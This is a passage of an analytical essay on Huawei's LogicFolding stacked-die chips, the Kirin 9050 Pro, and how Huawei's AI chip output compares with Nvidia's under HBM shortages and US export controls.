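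Huawei's own figure for its 2026 phone chip is close to this. The clock speed of its fastest processor cores rose by nearly 13%, from 2.75 to 3.1 gigahertz, and wires in a representative core became about 30% shorter. The pads are 1.5 micrometres apart, about twice the spacing of the chip's uppermost wires. If they were much further apart, signals would have to detour sideways to reach them, which would cancel some of the reduction in wire length.

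Vertical connections also add resistance and capacitance, and those that pass through the silicon take up room that transistors could use. He Tingbo's condition for folding a layer is that it must save more delay than its connections add. She says that critical paths in phone chips and memory meet this condition, but she has not yet said so of AI chips.

The paper also reports that transistor density rose from 155 to 238 million per square millimetre, calculated from the dimensions of the cells that make up the circuit. The new figure includes the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. Averaged over both dies, the density is 119 million per square millimetre of silicon, which is lower than before. Folding makes a chip more compact, but it does not get more transistors out of each wafer. This is a disadvantage for a company short of wafers, unless the gains in speed and power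 make up for it.

Huawei's third headline figure, 41% better power efficiency, is ambiguous. He Tingbo's *A time scaling theory for multi-layer electronic systems*, a July record of the same paper, describes it both as an efficiency gain and as a 41% cut in power at equal performance. A 41% gain in efficiency would cut power by only 29%, and a 41% cut in power would raise efficiency by 69%.

### Inside the Kirin 9050 Pro

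The chip went on sale in a folding phone in September 2026 as the Kirin 9050 Pro, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026). In *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*, Li (2026) reported Huawei's claim that power use fell by 41% in the main processor cores, 58% in the graphics processor and 66% in the part that runs AI models.

Geekerwan, a Chinese channel that tests hardware, found a smaller saving. 快科技's *韬定律表现如何！麒麟9050完整性能测试* (2026) reported that the processor used over 30% less power than the Kirin 9030 Pro's at the same clock speed. This is closer to the 29% saving implied by a 41% efficiency gain than to a 41% cut in power. It is still a large improvement for one year, since the manufacturing process was still the same generation and the processor's design had changed little.

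| Chip | Single-core score | Multi-core score |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 Pro | 1,596 | 6,802 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | 1,813 | 8,159 |
| MediaTek Dimensity 9400 | 2,520 | 8,571 |
| Apple A19 Pro | 3,421 | 10,099 |

The new chip scores 14% higher than its predecessor on one core and 20% higher on all cores, but Apple's chip is nearly twice as fast on one core. Huawei's phone limited its clock speed during the benchmark, and 快科技 estimates that the chip's real performance is 10% to 15% higher. Analysts at Bernstein put Huawei's phone chips about three years behind Apple's, compared with four for the previous generation, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026).

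When Huawei announced the technique, G. Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at the chip research firm TechInsights, found little new in it. *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* (Hutcheson, 2026) calls LogicFolding a rebranding of advanced packaging. Engineers had proposed stacking logic for five decades, he wrote, but cost and heat had held it back. Hutcheson thought the biggest unknown was how far China's chip-design software had advanced. He Tingbo agrees that the software matters. She says existing tools cannot properly treat several stacked dies as one circuit, and calls better ones the most important investment of the next decade.

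Teardowns support part of Hutcheson's criticism. IT之家 describes photographs by the firm Kurnal Insights that show two dies of about 121 square millimetres each, one for logic and the other for cache, the small, fast memory that a processor uses constantly. Downing (2026) asked in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* how much logic Huawei had really stacked, since the lower die is mostly cache and input and output circuits. The American company AMD already sells processors with cache on a separate bonded die.

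Huawei did more than copy AMD's design, though. Geekerwan had a laboratory slice the chip open, and Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the connections between the dies are much denser than AMD's and that every major block spans both layers. In the fastest core, the caches lie directly beneath the circuits that load data from them. The teardown found about 80,000 connections through the lower die, which reduce its usable area by 8%. He Tingbo had described this first version as conservative, with folding only along selected critical paths.

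Rivals can use LogicFolding too, which matters more to Ren's claim than whether it is new. Qualcomm, an American designer of phone chips, will license patents behind it, according to a Bloomberg report that Downing cites. That suggests Huawei invented something of value, but Qualcomm could combine it with denser transistors than SMIC can make.

### From phones to AI chips

Designers have another reason to stack AI chips. Memory and network connections sit along the edges of the computing die, while the arithmetic circuits fill its area. A square die 10 millimetres wide has an area of 100 square millimetres and a perimeter of 40 millimetres. Doubling the width raises these to 400 and 80, so the die has room for four times as many arithmetic circuits but only twice as many connections, and each circuit gets half as much data. Smaller transistors make this worse because they fit more arithmetic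 circuits within the same perimeter.

He Tingbo's remedy is to bond memory to the face of the die, where the room for connections grows with the area. Stacking logic on logic does not help with this problem because, as Epoch AI points out, it adds computing capacity without lengthening the die's edge.

Size and heat make AI chips much harder to stack than phone chips. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of dies the size of an earlier Kirin phone chip work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density. If manufacturers stack two untested dies, both would work in about 50% of stacks at the smaller size and 1% at the larger. Manufacturers can raise these yields by using smaller dies, or by testing dies before bonding them, which is impossible when they bond whole wafers. An AI chip also gives off hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, and in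 a stack the heat from one layer has to pass through another.

Huawei therefore plans to practise folding on phone chips first. Its first folded AI chip, the Ascend 990, is due around 2030. Nvidia expects to ship its Feynman chips in 2028, reportedly with stacked dies, on a 1.6 nm TSMC process. Epoch AI estimates that Feynman will have over 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint if both layers use that process, compared with 137 million for Huawei's unfolded 2028 Ascend chip.

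Huawei wants to reach the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. Under its plan, the density of its phone chips rises slowly to 292 million transistors per square millimetre in 2030, then jumps to 400 million in 2031. Two layers at the 2025 density could hold at most 310 million, so reaching 400 million needs a third layer, denser transistors or both. Even if Huawei reaches that density, Epoch AI expects the stacked chip to use more power and cost more than a single-layer chip made on a true 1.4 nm process.

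China starts from a good position in packaging. Its companies have assembled chips for the world for decades, and the memory maker YMTC already bonds wafers in the way LogicFolding requires. US export controls don't cover most of the equipment for bonding two layers, but they do cover some of the tools Huawei would need to raise yields and add a third layer.

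## Whether China can make enough chips under export controls

Ren's strong claim could mean that one Chinese cluster can do as much work as one American cluster (system parity), or that all of China's AI chips together can do as much as all of America's (total parity). Clustering can bring system parity, because Huawei can add chips to a cluster until it is powerful enough. It does little for total parity, because connecting chips doesn't increase China's supply of them.

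Chris McGuire, a critic of Huawei, deliberately assumed very high production at the company in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in December 2025. In his forecast, Huawei would make enough chips for about 4,700 CloudMatrix 384s and 600 Atlas 950s in the three years to the end of 2027. If each performs as well against Nvidia's racks as Huawei's ratings imply, together they would do the work of roughly 12,000 Nvidia racks. Nvidia would make almost 300,000 racks in the same period. Huawei's total would be about 4% of Nvidia's, even though each of its machines would outperform the Nvidia rack that Huawei compares it with.

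### "One generation behind"

In June 2025 Ren's description was fair whether he meant process nodes or products. The Ascend 910C was a 7 nm chip, while Nvidia's Blackwell used a 5 nm-class process. On paper the 910C had about 80% of the speed of the H100, which belongs to the generation before Blackwell. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers concluded it performed only 60% as well as an H100 in use.

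By late 2026 the description was out of date. The Ascend 950 is rated at one PFLOPS at 8-bit floating-point precision, about half the H100's rating, and Nvidia has since moved on two generations to Rubin. Rubin's manufacturing process fits 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 113 million for SMIC's best mass-production process. Epoch AI expects no Ascend to come close to Nvidia's late-2024 B200 until the 970 arrives in late 2028. It therefore puts Huawei three to four years behind until at least 2030.

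McGuire estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Epoch AI, using 4-bit arithmetic, puts the ratio at nearly 7 for 2026 and 17.5 for 2027. The forecasts agree closely, but both rely on the companies' published roadmaps, so both would be wrong if Nvidia fell behind its roadmap or Huawei exceeded its own.

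By McGuire's measure, the 950 is weaker than the 910C, and he suspects that SMIC is struggling to make powerful AI chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to improve yields. That explanation reflects better on Huawei's designers, but it also implies that SMIC's process limits what they can design.

### Twenty-five to one

To compare total output, Epoch AI converts every chip into H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the rated performance of one H100. A 950 counts as about 0.5 and a 910C as about 0.8. The last column below shows Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production, converted using those values.

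| Chip | Number | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM type, probably Chinese | 0.38 million |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM | 0.34 million |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 0.12 million |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 0.04 million |
| Total | 1.5 million | | 0.88 million |

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million H100s. Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei (5.9 million compared with 1.5 million), and its average chip is 6.6 times as strong (3.9 H100-equivalents compared with 0.59). Its chips' total computing power is therefore about 26 times that of Huawei's, which Epoch AI rounds to 25. To match Nvidia's output for the year, Huawei would have to make 39 million chips as strong as its current average.

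Outsiders have underestimated Huawei's production before. For 2025, the US Commerce Department expected 200,000 chips, and people familiar with Huawei's plans spoke of 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire doubled the 400,000 figure to 800,000 for his aggressive scenario, which matches Epoch AI's current estimate of what Huawei made. But even if Huawei made twice as many chips in 2026 as Epoch AI estimates, its output would be less than 8% of Nvidia's.

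These are company totals, and Nvidia sells to customers around the world. Counting other chipmakers would probably widen the gap between the countries. McGuire estimated that Google's own AI chips added about a third to Nvidia's output in 2025. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, would add about 12% to Huawei's output if it met a sales target of 300,000 chips.

### Memory as the bottleneck

Huawei's AI chip production in 2026 depends mainly on its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is hard to make because the manufacturer has to stack thin memory dies and connect them to the computing die through thousands of tiny wires. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to mass-produce it, and Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best.

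Before American restrictions on HBM took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign 16-gigabyte stacks. A 910C needs eight, so the stockpile could supply at most 1.6 million chips, and fewer after losses in packaging. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

Huawei has partly worked around the shortage by giving the 950PR a slower kind of memory, probably similar to what phones use, with half the bandwidth of the 910C's. The chip is meant for reading prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory. Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating answers. This is the sort of adaptation Ren described, and half of Huawei's chips in 2026 use it, but it makes those chips less versatile.

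Chinese HBM production should grow quickly. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will increase production from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028, and assumes that Huawei gets 65% to 75% of the output. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. The next table breaks down Nvidia's advantage over what Huawei could make with that memory. It leaves out foreign HBM and the 950PR, so the gap it shows for 2026 is far larger than 25 to 1.

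| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Arithmetic per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total arithmetic | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

Each total is the memory advantage multiplied by the figure per gigabyte. Huawei's memory supply will improve greatly by 2028, but by then Nvidia will pair each gigabyte with far more computing power. Weak chips will therefore replace memory as Huawei's main constraint.

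Huawei does better on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed because bandwidth has improved more slowly across the industry, so being three or four years behind leaves a smaller gap. A 950DT has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300 but less than a sixth of its 4-bit arithmetic speed. If the 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, and a B300 costs $40,000, buyers get the same bandwidth per dollar from either. Counting Huawei's output in H100-equivalents therefore understates how useful it is for generating text, though a gap of 32 to 1 is still very large.

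In an optimistic Epoch AI scenario for 2030, China begins processing 18 times as many HBM wafers a month as at the end of 2026. Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Smuggling would not close the gap either. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

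Forecasts this far ahead could be well off. Nvidia has not finalized the memory for its Rubin Ultra chip, and the high end of Epoch AI's estimate of the chip's arithmetic speed is twice the low end. But even at the edges of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Nvidia would out-produce Huawei by more than 20 to 1 through 2028 if Huawei were limited to Chinese HBM.

### Foreign parts in the 910C

CloudMatrix 384 is the best evidence for Ren's claim, but it does little to show that China can supply its own chips. A teardown of the chip it uses, the 910C, found computing dies from TSMC and memory from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around the controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo.

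McGuire estimates that TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made about 610,000 910Cs, with two dies each, and 300,000 of the older single-die 910B. Those chips contain about 1.5 million dies, so TSMC could have supplied all of them, with plenty left over for losses. SMIC also made some Ascend dies, but nobody outside the companies knows how many.

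Huawei designed CloudMatrix 384 and its network, but much of the silicon came from the foreign suppliers that the controls were supposed to cut off. The 950 is a better test of Chinese manufacturing because it depends much more on SMIC. Its smaller dies and the 950PR's slower memory suggest how much Huawei has to give up when it can't get foreign parts.

### The case for "practical"

None of this refutes Ren's modest claim, because that claim does not depend on matching American totals. McGuire notes that the largest AI data center operating in December 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so Huawei's output for 2026 amounts to about three such data centers. Many customers share that output, and half of the chips are 950PRs, but it is still enough for several large clusters. Huawei has begun to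 rent Ascend 950 clusters to customers abroad, which is surprising if it is severely short of chips.

Ren was also right about electricity. McGuire, who thinks Huawei is failing, agrees that China equals or surpasses the United States in power generation. If Huawei could make the 39 million chips it would need to match Nvidia in 2026, China could probably power them. They would use about 57 gigawatts if each drew as much power as a chip in CloudMatrix 384 (about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the network). China has added more generating capacity than that in an average year since 2011, although solar and wind plants run at full output only part of the time.

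The modest claim gets harder to sustain over time, at least for companies that train leading models. McGuire cites growth of 4.2 times a year since 2018 in the computing used for a leading training run. At that rate, it would grow about 18-fold in two years, while Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would grow about eightfold between 2026 and 2028. The gap matters less to a hospital or bank that runs a finished model.

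### What the shortfall means for export controls

McGuire concludes that the controls work. In his view, China matches or beats the United States in data, talent, algorithms and electricity, and lacks only computing power. He argues that Huawei is falling further behind while demand for computing soars. If it were catching up anyway, the controls would cost American companies sales without holding China back. He calculated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

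His case is strong on hardware, because Huawei lacks what the controls withhold, but weaker on AI itself. Chinese companies have built competitive models at much lower cost despite years of controls, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until it announced his resignation in November 2026, argued the opposite. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). On this view, a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei. Its money pays for better Ascend chips, its engineers find the faults in Huawei's software, and Huawei eventually has a product it can sell everywhere. Experts quoted by AFP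 similarly said the latest restrictions hurt in the short term but give Beijing more reason to speed up work on its own chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026).

Huawei is short of memory and good wafers, not customers, which weakens Huang's argument. McGuire says the company already can't make enough 910Cs for the Chinese market. Extra demand will produce few extra chips until CXMT and SMIC expand. That takes years, and SMIC also needs equipment that the controls cover. The argument is more convincing for the 2030s than for 2026.

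SemiAnalysis takes a third position. Its analysts admired the network in CloudMatrix 384 and warn against judging Huawei by individual chips, but they also stress that many foreign parts reached the company through loopholes. If those parts made the 910C possible, Washington has a reason to enforce the controls better, whether or not it allows sales of finished chips.

The H200 tested both McGuire's and Huang's views. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and Washington later cleared ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong in early November 2026 because the Chinese government would not approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Measured in H100-equivalents, those chips equal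 about two thirds of Huawei's output for the year.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave no reason and said Nvidia had no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each.

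McGuire thought Beijing was almost certainly bargaining for a better chip when it refused the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip. Washington offered a much better one, and Beijing still limited imports. Beijing seems willing to accept a shortage to protect Chinese chipmakers. This undercuts Huang's hope that sales would keep China dependent on American technology. It also means that Beijing caused part of China's 2026 shortage itself, so McGuire can't attribute all of it to the controls.

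### What Chinese developers run on

The companies that train China's leading models do not treat Ascend clusters as a full substitute. McGuire writes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing its biggest constraint, most recently in the December 2025 technical paper for its V3.2 model.

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, appears to have gone to some trouble to get Nvidia chips. The US government says Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds to train its models (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). In November, Bloomberg reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Such servers usually hold eight chips, so the deal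 would cover only about 256.

Chinese companies used to have a legal way around the controls, because American rules let them rent time in foreign data centers on chips they could not own. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. BIS (2026), the US export control bureau, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

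Under the rule, a supplier needs a license to provide advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data center that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, while training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips. Linked data centers count as one, which prevents a cloud company from avoiding the limit by splitting a large Chinese customer's computing among them.

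Data centers that already provide such services have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. And it makes it harder for foundries to accept orders from unapproved chip designers, which is how Huawei obtained its TSMC dies. The government is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the details.

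Chinese developers expect delays. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, with about three trillion parameters, in November 2026, but people familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the new restrictions could push it into 2027. Another cause is that American companies have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. In the meantime, Z.AI released a model with a new design and 750 billion parameters, which it says performs as well as models three or four times the size. If so, this is a case of mathematics making up for scarce hardware.

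Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, The Business Times reported, citing similar anonymous sources. Moonshot could presumably rent Ascend clusters from Huawei instead, but its estimate suggests it doubts it could get enough of them, or use them well enough, to keep its current pace.
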